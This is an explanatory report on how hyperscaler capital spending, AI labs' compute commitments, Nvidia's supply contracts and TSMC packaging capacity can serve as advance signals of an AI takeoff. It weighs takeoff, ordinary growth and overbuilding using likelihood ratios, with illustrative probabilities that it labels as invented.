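# Capital spending and compute demand as advance signals of AI takeoff

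## What investment data can and cannot warn of

An AI takeoff is a period in which the capability of AI systems, and then their effect on the economy, grows much faster than before. Nobody has yet observed one, but some researchers think one could begin within a few years, and people who want advance warning have started to watch how much companies spend on computing. Most of that spending is capital expenditure (capex), which is spending on assets that last more than a year. For AI, these assets are servers full of accelerators (chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia's GPUs or Google's TPUs), the buildings that house them and the equipment that powers them. Much of the money comes from the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and data-centre operators, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle. US investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of GDP in the first quarter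 of 2026, double its earlier share, according to *AI data centers*, a collection of findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the inputs to AI.

Capital spending on compute can be read as a warning of AI takeoff because companies that see the technology more closely than outsiders do are committing their own money years ahead. But they would do the same if they expected AI only to sell well, and they are sometimes wrong even with their own money at stake.

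### Takeoff with and without more chips

A takeoff could in principle come from human researchers with ever more computing power. The version that worries people most is an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI and each gain speeds up the next. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes it as an acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. It can happen in two ways, and investment data bear on them very differently.

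A software intelligence explosion comes from better algorithms and training while the stock of chips stays roughly fixed. Each cycle of improvement is quick because a developer can use an improved model for research almost as soon as it exists. An explosion that also needs more chips, factories and power has to wait for manufacturers and builders, and Chan and colleagues estimate that each cycle then takes years.

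Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) model this difference in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Each link in a loop has an elasticity, the percentage by which an output rises when one input rises by 1%, and the strength of the loop is the product of these elasticities. In the software loop, more efficient algorithms make AI systems more capable, and more capable systems find further improvements faster. Past discoveries also affect new ones directly, because they can make the next idea easier or harder to find. If chips and staff are held fixed, progress accelerates when a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency increases the flow of new improvements by more than 1%, counting both effects. Below that threshold, progress fades. Researchers disagree about which side of the threshold AI is on, and the paper's own rough calculation puts the software loop below it for now.

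The same model includes a longer loop in which capability raises revenue, revenue buys computing power, and computing power raises capability. Cunningham and colleagues think this loop is clearly already under way inside individual AI firms, though they expect the larger economic loops to be slower than the software one. Outsiders can track this loop through suppliers' orders and company accounts, whereas a software explosion would run on chips that somebody had already bought.

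(The vocabulary is not settled. Cunningham and colleagues reserve "intelligence explosion" for capability that goes to infinity in finite time. The broader sense is more useful for reading investment data, since a tenfold acceleration that later petered out would still be something to want warning of.)

### From a belief to a working model

If the managers of a hyperscaler come to expect far more demand for AI, or far more capable AI, they budget for it. A listed company discloses part of that budget as guidance in its quarterly results. The company then makes purchase commitments, which are contractual promises to buy goods or capacity in future. These appear in its accounts before any of the money counts as capex. Next, it orders chips and power, takes delivery, and gets the data centre running. Only then can anyone use the data centre to train a model, run research experiments or do inference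 (running a trained model to produce output).

Going from expectation to signed commitment is fast, taking perhaps a few months. The next step is getting chips, and the lead time, from placing an order to receiving working capacity, depends on the queue. If the factories have room, delivery probably takes months. If they are full, the buyer has to wait for earlier orders to clear or for the supplier to expand, and a new chip fabrication plant typically takes three to five years to build, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026).

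Getting power takes even longer. *How Long Does It Take to Power a Data Center?* (Lovely, 2026) reports that the shell of a data centre takes 18 to 24 months to build in most US markets, but that electricity takes an average of four years, a figure from the property firm JLL. In 2022 the wait for electricity was 12 to 18 months. Large transformers alone take two to four years from most manufacturers, and a 100-megawatt connection takes seven years on average in Northern Virginia, the world's biggest data-centre market.

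The largest AI sites nevertheless go up faster than these averages suggest. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), which tracks big American sites through satellite images and permits, reports that they take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt of power, about what a million US homes draw. This is partly because Lovely counts from the developer's first request to the utility, while Epoch AI counts from the first visible work on the land, so a company that secures its power before it clears the ground looks quick in Epoch AI's data. Builders can also choose sites that already have electrical equipment. Epoch AI expects OpenAI's planned data centre at Lordstown to draw on the grid because the Foxconn plant there already has a substation. The range also rests partly on projections. When Epoch AI published it in November 2025, it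 expected five of the sites to pass a gigawatt only during the following year.

Epoch AI assumes that a data center starts operating 150 days after its roof is completed, which allows time for fitting out, installing racks and connecting the network. It pushes the date back if cooling or power is missing. Large campuses then open in stages. For Microsoft's Fairwater, Epoch forecast a first phase in March 2026 and full operation eighteen months later, in September 2027. Inference can begin as soon as the first racks work, but a frontier training run can take three months or more, according to the figure Chan and colleagues use.

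Based on Epoch's construction times plus the training run, it takes between about fifteen months and nearly four years to get from the first earthworks to a model trained at gigawatt scale. Any wait for a grid connection before construction adds to this, though a company can train a smaller model on an early phase of the data center.

A data centre that opens in October 2026 is largely evidence of what its owner believed in 2024 or 2025, and sometimes well before that. Because the supply chain is so slow, a startling advance this week at a frontier lab (a developer of the most capable models, such as OpenAI or Anthropic) would hardly change the number of chips arriving next quarter, which the factories have already sold. But new orders could jump, and so could the price of the chips already running.

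An order does not always lead to a working data centre, and a working data centre does not guarantee a capable model. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion of its Abilene site, and Lordstown has banned future data centres; Epoch AI gives both as reasons for caution about OpenAI's building programme. Lovely warns contractors that they may end up with a completed building and no power agreement.

### Expectation, scarcity and use

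Guidance, purchase commitments, chip orders, power contracts and order backlogs (what customers have signed for and suppliers have not yet delivered) look furthest ahead, by years in the case of power, but they record only expectations that companies are willing to back with money. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, treats the investment of the big technology firms as an implicit forecast worth taking seriously, but gives reasons to discount it. The firms that spend most also make some of the boldest claims about AI, so their claims and budgets reinforce each other and are not independent evidence. A firm may also spend because it fears a rival will get there first, however likely it thinks success is. And a handful of very rich companies with few comparably attractive places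 to invest might spend heavily on AI without any firm view of when it will transform anything.

Five hyperscalers raising their budgets in the same month should not count as five separate forecasts. A power contract for 2029 also doesn't show whether the buyer expects an automated researcher or just many more chatbot customers.

The GPU rental price, the cost of using one accelerator for one hour, reflects scarcity. It is the natural place to look for a sudden change in demand because it can move quickly and covers chips that are already in operation. But the price also depends on supply, so it will rise if a large site gets its power six months late, just as it will if the labs have found a worthwhile use for every spare chip. Except in long contracts, it provides almost no information about the future.

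Token counts and revenue measure what people do with AI rather than what they hope for from it, but these figures arrive late. A token is the unit of text or other data that a model reads or writes, and providers bill by it. Sarma and colleagues separate the moment a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in products and from the point where it measurably affects the economy or security. Public usage figures measure deployment. The gaps between these stages vary widely: American manufacturing saw sector-wide productivity gains from electrification two to four decades after the first adoption, while ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Revenue also leaves out the AI that a lab runs for its own research, which is where Chan and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion to start. They argue that AI systems could take over a substantial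 part of that research before anyone outside the lab could tell.

### Three explanations of the same boom

At least three accounts of the world fit a very large rise in AI spending.

Heavy spending on AI chips and data centers has at least three possible explanations. One is that a takeoff is near, and capability will start to grow much faster than its recent trend within, say, two or three years. Another is that AI is an ordinary, profitable industry whose customers want more of the product each year and pay enough to cover the chips. A third is that the industry is overbuilding, and the revenue to justify the capacity will not arrive in time. Bengio and colleagues describe the current investments as a bet on uncertain returns, and companies may cut their spending sharply if the revenue fails to appear. Such a cut would also hold back capability, because the computing power behind the largest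 training runs has grown about fivefold a year and could not keep growing at that rate without the money.

The indicators should behave roughly as follows.

| Hypothesis | Guidance, orders, power contracts | Rental prices | Tokens and revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takeoff is near | Climb steeply; buyers pay extra for early delivery | Rise even for old chips, while new supply arrives | Break above trend, possibly late |
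| Ordinary, profitable growth | Climb more or less in step with revenue | Drift down as better chips appear, with some spikes | Stay near trend; revenue covers the cost of capacity |
| Overbuilding | Climb, then give way to cuts and cancellations | Fall hard as capacity outruns demand | Grow, but more slowly than capacity |

The takeoff row describes a takeoff that needs more hardware or that buyers anticipate. During a software explosion inside one lab, every column might still look like ordinary growth until quite late.

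These hypotheses also do not correspond one-to-one with forecasts of capability. The OECD scenarios for 2030 that Bengio and colleagues present range from a stall in progress, through slower and continued progress, to acceleration. A stall would make overbuilding more likely, but companies can also overbuild while the technology improves on schedule, if customers are slow to adopt it. Sarma and colleagues describe economic sceptics who may well accept that very capable AI is close but still expect it to spread through the economy slowly. If they are right, a takeoff in capability could coincide with heavy losses for the people who financed it. The simplest way to keep the hypotheses from overlapping is to count that case as takeoff, even though it would look like overbuilding in the accounts.

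### What makes a signal informative

The likelihood ratio is the tool for deciding between explanations like these. It measures how much more probable an observation is under one hypothesis than under another:

likelihood ratio = P(signal if a takeoff is near) ÷ P(signal if AI is an ordinary industry)

Multiplying the odds one held before the observation by this ratio gives the odds one should hold after it.

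A reader might start by assigning a 10% probability to a takeoff, 60% to ordinary growth and 30% to overbuilding (all the numbers here are invented). The hyperscalers then announce another increase in capex. One would expect that just before a takeoff, but also in a profitable industry with impatient customers, or in a bubble that has not burst. If the announcement had a 90% chance under each hypothesis, every likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.9 = 1, and the reader should still assign 10% to a takeoff. An increase of $100 billion would be no more informative than one of $10 billion unless the larger sum had been more probable under the takeoff hypothesis than under the other two, and after the announcement it is much too easy to decide that it was.

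Now suppose that rental prices for three-year-old chips rise for a whole year while the supply of new chips doubles, and that the chance of this is 60% if a takeoff is near, 30% under ordinary growth and 10% under overbuilding. The signal is then twice as likely if a takeoff is near as under ordinary growth, and six times as likely as under overbuilding. Updating the reader's probabilities gives about 22% for a takeoff, 67% for ordinary growth and 11% for overbuilding. The probability of a takeoff has more than doubled, but the signal is mostly evidence against overbuilding, and it has raised the probability of ordinary growth too.

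Likelihood ratios from several signals can be multiplied only if the signals are independent given the hypothesis, and figures from a single supply chain seldom are. Multiplying their ratios can count one decision four times, because the same rack of servers may appear as an order at the chip maker, a purchase commitment at the hyperscaler, part of a backlog at the memory supplier and, some quarters later, capex.

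## Reading the capital spending of cloud companies and AI labs

Capex comes last in that chain, but outsiders can follow it more easily than anything before it, because listed companies publish it every quarter and very few companies matter. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) examined ten years of data on more than 500 large American companies and found that the technology sector's heavy capex came from fewer than six of them, over just two years. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta therefore account for most of the boom, with Oracle a smaller fifth. Their figures are hard to add up because the companies don't all count the same things as capex.

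### Building a comparable series

Amazon and Alphabet report capex as the cash they paid for property and equipment. Meta adds the principal it repaid on finance leases, which are rentals that accounting rules treat as purchases, usually because they run for most of the asset's life. Microsoft's headline figure includes the full value of a finance lease in the quarter it begins, even though the rent is due over many years. None of the four companies includes ordinary rentals, called operating leases, in capex.

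Microsoft (2026) reported capex of $41 billion for April to June 2026. This included $5.6 billion of new finance leases, mostly for large data-centre sites. Cash payments were $35.8 billion. (The leases and cash payments add up to slightly more than total capex because Microsoft often receives equipment in one quarter and pays for it in another.) Leases can badly distort growth rates. Three quarters earlier, finance leases made up $11.1 billion of Microsoft's $34.9 billion capex, according to Converge Digest. Total capex grew by 17% between those two quarters, but capex without leases grew by 49%, from $23.8 billion to $35.4 billion.

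Cash payments are the fairer basis for comparing companies, as long as one keeps a separate record of what they rent. Comparisons also need to account for differences in fiscal years. Microsoft's fiscal year ends in June, so calendar 2026 combines the second half of its fiscal 2026 and the first half of its fiscal 2027.

The table uses calendar years and each company's own headline measure, in billions of dollars. The 2024 and 2025 figures come from the companies' published results. For 2026, Amazon's plan comes from the Italian news site LaC News24 (2026), Alphabet's from *雲端三大廠喊增資本支出* (2026) on the Taiwanese news site udn, and Microsoft's and Meta's from *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026).

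| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Plan for 2026 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 83 | 132 | about 220 | Cash purchases, including warehouses |
| Microsoft | 76 | 118 | about 170 | Purchases plus new finance leases; narrower since July 2026 |
| Alphabet | 53 | 91 | 195–205 | Cash purchases |
| Meta | 39 | 72 | up to 145 | Cash purchases plus lease principal |
| Total | about 250 | about 413 | about 735 | Mixed |

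The total rose by about 65% in 2025, and the plans imply a further rise of nearly 80% in 2026. Microsoft spent $31.9 billion, $41 billion and $45.2 billion in the first three quarters of 2026, already as much as in all of 2025. Alphabet spent $44.9 billion in the second quarter and $51.4 billion in the third. An analysis by the financial magazine Barron's, carried in Mint (2026), puts the five hyperscalers' spending at $330 billion in the first half of the year and says analysts expect $469 billion in the second. Much of the 2026 figure was therefore still a forecast when autumn began.

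Most of the companies have said whether their capital spending will rise in 2027, but not by how much. Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, expects a significant increase and has promised details with the fourth-quarter results. udn's *微軟資本支出低於預期！揭原因非AI投資縮手 CoreWeave、Nebius盤後重挫* (2026) reports that Alphabet forecast more than $300 billion, but her quoted remarks don't include that figure. It is close to the $301 billion that analysts expected, so it may have come from them. Microsoft expects growth in fiscal 2027. Only Oracle has said when its spending will peak. It expects capex to be highest in its fiscal 2027 and 2028 and to fall in 2029. Bank of America estimates that the hyperscalers will spend a total of $1.16 trillion in 2027, according to LaC News24.

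Roughly two thirds of Microsoft's April-to-June capex went to short-lived assets, mainly processors, and the rest to buildings and other things that last for decades. When an analyst asked Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, how the company would protect itself if the industry overbuilt, she replied that processors have relatively short lead times, so if demand changes "you just slow down" the largest part of the spending. She said the company could also reschedule much of its construction. If she is right, a capex plan commits a company to less spending than its size suggests.

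### Microsoft's $190 billion, $175 billion and $170 billion

All three figures are for calendar 2026. *Microsoft, Meta, and Google just announced billions more in AI spending* (Gerut, 2026) reported that in April Hood expected Microsoft to invest $190 billion during the year, about $25 billion of it because component prices had risen.

In July Microsoft lowered its capex forecast by about $15 billion, to $175 billion, because of an accounting change. It had decided to assume that its data centres last 25 years instead of 15. Under a common rule of thumb, a lease is a finance lease, which is treated as a purchase, if it covers at least three quarters of the asset's life. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a 15-year building but only 60% of a 25-year one, so the same contract stops being a finance lease and drops out of capex. Hood said that the company's investment expectations were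 otherwise unchanged.

The October figure of $170 billion reflects late deliveries. Herrera gives it as calendar 2026, which is about the sum of the $118.1 billion Microsoft spent in the first nine months of that year and the little over $50 billion it expected to spend in the last three. Some reports give a different year, and udn gives both fiscal 2027 and calendar 2027. If the figure were for fiscal 2027, spending of at least $95 billion in the first half of that year would leave less than $75 billion for the second half, when Hood expected spending to accelerate.

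Under April's definition, Microsoft's October plan is about $185 billion, a cut of less than 3%. Comparing only the first and last of these numbers would make the cut look larger than 10%.

### The missing five billion dollars

That reduction comes from a single quarter. In July Microsoft forecast capex of more than $50 billion for July to September, and in October it reported $45.2 billion. Analysts had expected an average of $50.7 billion, according to udn. Shares in CoreWeave and Nebius fell by about 5% in after-hours trading. Both are neoclouds, newer companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and Microsoft is a large customer of each. Microsoft is at the centre of the boom, so spending about a tenth less than it planned naturally raises the suspicion that demand is weakening.

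Hood blamed late deliveries of third-party capacity. Mint's *Strategic shift or temporary delay?* identifies this as "GPU-as-a-Service contracts", under which Microsoft rents computing power from outside providers. Such a contract can count as a finance lease, which enters the accounts only when the supplier makes the equipment available. If a neocloud is two months late, its customer's capex falls by the value of the lease, regardless of the customer's demand for chips.

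The rest of the plan fits this account. Microsoft's July forecasts for the quarter and the year implied spending of about $52 billion from October to December, and its October forecast for the year implied the same amount. Microsoft cut the missing $5 billion from its 2026 forecast and changed nothing else. Hood expected the delayed capacity in the first half of 2027, on top of higher spending on processors.

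Revenue at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, grew by 48%, against a forecast of about 45%, and Hood said that demand still exceeded supply. About 75% of the quarter's capex went on short-lived assets, up from 50% a year earlier. Spending on these assets, mainly processors and similar equipment, roughly doubled from $17 billion to $34 billion. Some of the rise in the percentage occurred because many building leases no longer count as capex, but that change doesn't affect the dollar amounts for equipment.

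Spending can also exceed forecasts by this much. In the same quarter of 2025, Microsoft spent $34.9 billion when its managers had predicted $30 billion (Directions on Microsoft, 2025). Finance leases came to $11.1 billion that quarter, so a few large sites starting some weeks early or late could explain the gap.

Microsoft's explanation is open to some doubt because it comes from the company itself, and managers would rather report a late supplier than a weak market. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Reports $45.2 Billion in Capital Spending and Delayed Capacity Deliveries* (2026) relays reports by Bloomberg and CNBC that Microsoft is reviewing its relationships with specialist AI clouds. One such company, IREN, has postponed a revenue target into 2027, which could reflect either late construction or a customer in no hurry. Hood's account will look right if Microsoft takes the delayed capacity by June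 2027, but weak demand will look more likely if it lets the contracts lapse.

Even so, the shortfall should barely change anyone's estimate of a takeoff. Suppose the chance of the shortfall was 20% if a takeoff is near, 20% under ordinary growth and 25% under overbuilding (these numbers are also invented). The reader who started with 10%, 60% and 30% for these three cases would move to about 9%, 56% and 35%.

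### Forecasts that keep falling short

Errors in long-range forecasts are far larger. In the Barron's analysis carried by Mint, analysts' average estimates of fiscal 2027 capex had risen since their first forecasts by an average of 183% across the five hyperscalers, compared with an average revision of 33% over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet rose 266%, from $82 billion to $301 billion. Estimates rose 262% for Oracle, 162% for Meta, 147% for Amazon and 78% for Microsoft. Microsoft's figure is the hardest to compare because its fiscal 2027 ends six months before Alphabet's and the lease change has reduced the capex it reports.

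Capital spending far above forecast is potentially more informative than the level of spending, because it means that managers learned or decided something outsiders had not foreseen. By the time Alphabet reports $200 billion of capex, it has been telling investors for months to expect about that much, so the report itself adds almost nothing.

But analysts underestimate capex in ordinary years too, so this surprise has to be compared with their usual error. A forecast that starts at 100 usually ends at about 133. This time it ended at 283, a little over twice the usual result. A coming takeoff is only one possible explanation for the excess. Higher component prices account for some of it. Analysts also tend to follow company guidance, so their revisions largely repeat what the companies have already announced.

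Much of the surprise also dates from some time ago. Analysts' first estimate of Alphabet's 2027 capital spending was $82 billion, less than the company went on to spend in 2025, so they can't have seen most of the boom coming. The latest revisions are a more useful current signal. The midpoint of Alphabet's own guidance for 2026 rose from $180 billion to $185 billion in April and to $200 billion in July, then didn't change in October. The midpoint of Meta's rose from $125 billion to $135 billion in April. Increases of 3% to 8% suggest that demand is running somewhat ahead of plan, not that managers have suddenly concluded that AI will soon do its own research. With factories full, though, such a change of mind might affect their contracts before it affected this year's capex.

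Investors did not take the July increase as good news either, and Alphabet's shares fell by 7% the next day. Goldman Sachs's strategists have since called the consensus for 2027 "likely too conservative". Anyone who agrees should already expect another upward revision, and so should not count it as new evidence.

### Purchase commitments and order backlogs

At the end of September 2026, Alphabet had future purchase commitments of $924 billion, according to udn, and a further $152 billion in other obligations and leases that had not yet begun. Together they come to more than five times its planned capex for 2026. The total has no yearly schedule and may include long contracts for things such as electricity and services, which never become capex, so it doesn't show how much Alphabet will spend on data centres or when.

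A purchase commitment is still much firmer than guidance. Alphabet can withdraw a forecast at any time, but to cancel an order it would normally have to negotiate with the supplier or pay. Large commitments also limit the flexibility Hood described, because a company can slow only the purchases it hasn't already committed to.

Microsoft also has large lease commitments outside its capex. CNA's *Microsoft says cash will keep flowing from AI, shares rise*, a Reuters report from July, gives a figure of $329.1 billion for data-centre leases that had not yet started. They start between fiscal 2027 and fiscal 2033, and some depend on conditions in the contract. Since the change in buildings' useful lives, many will probably begin as operating leases and never enter capex. A series that ignores them will understate Microsoft's expansion more each year.

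Google Cloud's backlog of customer orders stood at $462 billion in April, nearly double what it was a quarter earlier, and Alphabet expected just over half of it to become revenue within two years. Microsoft's backlog was $678 billion at the end of June, and the company expected to recognise about 30% of it as revenue within twelve months. Microsoft's backlog includes commercial contracts of every kind, including office software, so it is not a measure of AI demand.

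Microsoft's backlog had grown by 84% in a year, but by only 25% with OpenAI left out, and from those two percentages one can work out that OpenAI supplied at least 70% of the growth. A single customer's optimism can therefore look like a surge in demand across the market. (The most recent quarter was different. The backlog rose by about $50 billion, and Microsoft attributes all of that to customers other than frontier labs.)

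Backlogs can also understate use. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported that existing cloud customers were exceeding their commitments by more than 50%. Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* had reported more cloud deals above $1 billion in 2025 than in the previous three years combined. Customers using more than they signed for is good evidence against overbuilding, but much weaker evidence of a takeoff as opposed to ordinary growth, since buyers of any successful product may exceed their commitments.

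### How firm the labs' plans are

The figures that make the biggest headlines are the least certain. Reports have put OpenAI's computing plans at $1.4 trillion, $600 billion, $750 billion and $856 billion, but these figures measure different things. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had committed to spend $1.4 trillion to develop 30 gigawatts of computing resources. Business Standard's *OpenAI expects $600 bn in compute spending through 2030 ahead of IPO* (2026) reported that in February 2026 the company was aiming for roughly $600 billion through 2030. The second figure is less than half the first, but it covers a fixed period, so comparing the two doesn't show how much OpenAI cut.

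The later figures are more comparable. Mint's *OpenAI’s Planned Cloud Spending Hits $750 Billion as Computing Efforts Ramp Up* reports that planned spending through 2030 rose from about $600 billion to about $750 billion after new agreements with cloud providers. A presentation that OpenAI prepared in July gave $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, calculates that this is 43% above February's $600 billion target, but warns that some of the gap may come from different definitions, since February's figure was for compute and July's was for computing power and infrastructure.

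Only part of the projected $856 billion rests on contracts, and the best guide to that part is an estimate by Mark Moerdler, an analyst at Bernstein, reported in 杨 (2026), *伯恩斯坦：OpenAI 至 2030 年算力基础设施支出或达 6140 亿美元*. Moerdler added up OpenAI's disclosed agreements, including about $300 billion with Oracle, $250 billion with Microsoft and $138 billion with Amazon, and found that they imply $614 billion of spending by 2030 if every contract runs on schedule. On that estimate, more than a quarter of the $856 billion has no disclosed contract behind it. OpenAI does not already owe the $614 billion, because charges begin as each site opens, and delaying or cancelling a site would postpone or remove them. The agreement with CoreWeave has a ceiling of $22.4 billion but no guaranteed minimum.

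OpenAI's plan also relies on money it doesn't yet have. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* compares the $856 billion with projected revenue of $840 billion over the same years. Adding $262 billion of other spending leaves a gap of $278 billion.

Anthropic has given more detail because it is preparing to sell shares to the public. A September draft of its prospectus put its infrastructure spending at $518 billion or more over a decade, with six partners. About 80% of that is non-cancellable or payable whether or not Anthropic uses the capacity, according to CNA's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals*. Under its agreement with Amazon, for example, Anthropic must spend at least $110 billion by April 2036 and, according to Mint's *Explained*, must pay the difference if it falls short. But the total also includes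 up to $84.5 billion for capacity from Elon Musk's xAI, most of which Anthropic can cancel with 90 days' notice.

But a guaranteed payment still depends on the customer's ability to make it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers have delivered, more than twice its annualized revenue for the second quarter of 2026. If that revenue doesn't grow, the companies that built the capacity will also lose money.

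Adding the labs' spending plans to the hyperscalers' capital spending would count some money twice. The $110 billion that Anthropic owes Amazon pays for the use of servers that count in Amazon's own capital spending, this year or later.

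## Reading chip orders, packaging capacity and memory backlogs

The servers counted in capital spending contain chips that a factory started making most of a year earlier, usually with capacity reserved well before then. Chip orders therefore signal a change in demand earlier than capital spending does, but they are less reliable because customers have good reasons to order more than they need during a shortage.

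### From wafer to server

Nvidia designs accelerators but leaves the manufacturing to others. TSMC, a Taiwanese company that makes chips to its customers' designs, produces the processors on wafers, silicon discs 30 centimetres across. An advanced wafer goes through hundreds of operations over three to four months. Meanwhile, SK hynix, Samsung or Micron makes the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), a stack of thin, vertically connected memory chips. Making a stack takes about half a year.

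Advanced packaging then joins the processor to its memory. In TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), both sit on an interposer, a layer of silicon that carries data between them (TecnoAndroid, *TSMC CoWoS*, 2026). Packaging takes another month or two. All of TSMC's packaging plants are in Taiwan, so the company has to fly wafers there from its factory in Arizona.

Testing comes next and is becoming a bottleneck. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips take three to four times longer to test than the previous generation, and the newer Rubin chips could take up to seven times longer. Server makers then need a few weeks to build the chips into racks. Nvidia's largest customers got their first Rubin systems running in about a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates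 $20 billion* (2026).

If every factory had spare capacity, the whole process would take nine or ten months, with memory the slowest part. The processing times are industry rules of thumb and vary by product. If a factory is full, it needs more tools. *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) puts the wait for packaging tools at seven to nine months or more. The wait for the lithography machines that print the most advanced chips is usually over a year.

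The table compares these times with how far ahead companies have recently planned or committed. NVIDIA's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) is the source for Amazon's order, and DIGITIMES's *傳2027年CoWoS月產能至少20萬片 設備廠苦等台積訂單分配完畢* (2026) is the source for TSMC's tool forecast.

| Step | Time needed | Recent orders or plans |
|---|---|---|
| Processor wafers | 3–4 months | Nvidia's supply contracts, mostly up to January 2028 |
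| HBM | About 6 months | SK hynix's contracts, up to five years |
| Packaging and testing | 1–2 months | A five-year contract for interposers, with output rising from early 2028 |
| Server assembly and installation | 1–2 months | Amazon's order for 2 million Nvidia GPUs, delivered up to mid-2028 |
| Packaging tools | 7–9 months or more | TSMC's forecast for all of 2027, given to suppliers in early 2026 |
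| New factory | 3–5 years | The owner's forecast of demand |

Customers are ordering much further ahead than manufacturing requires. Memory doesn't take five years to make, so a five-year contract mainly shows that the buyer expects memory to stay scarce. A buyer that expected a takeoff within a year would have little use for supply in 2030 and would try to get chips sooner by outbidding other customers. There is some sign of this at TSMC, where customers who want more than their allocation may have to pay premiums that raise some costs by up to 25%. But a company with an ordinary product and impatient customers might pay those premiums too.

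### Nvidia's $390 billion of supply commitments

Nvidia has to reserve parts and factory time before it can promise chips to customers. Its commitments to suppliers were $119 billion at the end of April 2026, when the first quarter of its fiscal 2027 closed. They rose to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. In October 2025 they had been $50.3 billion, according to a company filing reproduced by Boardroom Alpha, so they grew almost eightfold in a year while Nvidia's quarterly revenue doubled.

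Most of the recent increase is for memory, though the exact share is not public. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the rise to $279 billion was "primarily for memory procurement", in a statement carried by Jon Peddie Research, and Nvidia attributed the rise to $390 billion primarily to multiyear memory contracts. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion* (2026) gives $160 billion for memory in the July quarter, but that is the quarter's entire increase, so it is only an upper limit. If "primarily" means more than half, memory accounts for between $136 billion and $271 billion of the increase over the two quarters.

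A longer contract can raise commitments even when yearly purchases don't rise. If a company that buys $40 billion of memory a year signs for three years instead of one, its commitments go from $40 billion to $120 billion. Higher memory prices also raise the dollar value of the same order.

The delivery schedule is more useful than the total. The right-hand column below shows the estimated cost of the goods Nvidia expects to sell, based on its own forecasts of revenue and profit margin.

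| Period | Commitments due | Estimated cost of goods sold |
|---|---|---|
| Rest of fiscal 2027 (to January 2027) | $69 billion | About $37 billion |
| Fiscal 2028 (to January 2028) | $203 billion | About $200–207 billion |
| Fiscal 2029 | $92 billion | No forecast |
| Fiscal 2030 and later | $26 billion | No forecast |

For fiscal 2028, Nvidia has already committed to buy roughly as much as it should need for the 75% revenue growth it forecasts. The comparison is approximate because some of its costs aren't for supplies and some deliveries will go into products for the following year. At a similar margin, its commitments for fiscal 2029 would support less than half of 2028's sales. Nvidia presumably expects to sell more than that and will order the rest later, so we can infer very little from these commitments about its expectations for 2029.

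The $69 billion due by January is nearly twice the cost of what Nvidia expects to sell in that time. Nvidia could be building up stock for the following year or paying early for factory capacity. If it is building up stock, inventory in its January accounts should rise by roughly $30 billion. That would be reasonable for a company about to grow by 75%, but alarming if the growth didn't happen.

All this supply depends on what Nvidia's customers say they want. In August, their forecasts implied that Nvidia's sales would double in fiscal 2028, but Nvidia said it could supply only enough for growth of about 70%. Customers were therefore asking for about 18% more than Nvidia could deliver, and if they had overstated their needs by that much, there would be no shortage. Nvidia later raised its growth forecast to 75%, citing stronger demand and more supply. As long as supply limits sales, Nvidia's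 revenue mostly measures how fast its suppliers can expand.

### How much packaging TSMC can do

In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, described its CoWoS capacity as "extremely tight" (Wang, 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). It was still short in September (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). Outsiders' estimates of this capacity, in wafers per month, don't agree and often mix year-end rates with annual averages. The year-end rate is the factories' monthly capacity in December, which is higher than the annual average when capacity is growing.

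udn's *TPU、AWS 需求強勁 法人上修台積電 CoWoS 產能預估* reports a June estimate from analysts at an insurance group's investment arm. The later analysts' estimates are in udn's *台積電 CoWoS 產能擴產仍無法跟上 AI 需求 訂單外溢非台積電陣營*, the market talk comes from Chen's July article, and Tom's Hardware relays the industry estimates cited by the research firm TrendForce.

| Estimate | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
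| Analysts, June 2026 | – | 180,000 | 220,000 | Year-end |
| Market talk, July 2026 | – | At least 200,000 | – | Rate reached during the year |
| Analysts, after July 2026 | 130,000 | – | 260,000 | Year-end |
| Industry estimates via TrendForce | Over 106,000 | 227,000 | – | Unclear |

TrendForce's two figures fit the other estimates best if 106,000 is an average for 2026 and 227,000 is a year-end rate for 2027. Capacity would then grow by about 75% from December 2026 to December 2027, although the two figures seem to show it more than doubling in a year. If 227,000 were the average for 2027, capacity would have to rise from 130,000 at the start of that year to above 320,000 at the end, well beyond what anyone else expects even for 2028.

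Whether there is a shortage in 2027 also depends on which capacity estimate is used. DIGITIMES's research arm puts customers' demand for TSMC's CoWoS that year at 2.165 million wafers, an average of about 180,000 a month, according to udn's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If monthly capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 180,000 during the year, it averages 155,000 and TSMC falls 14% short. If it rises to 227,000, the average is almost 180,000 and the shortage nearly disappears.

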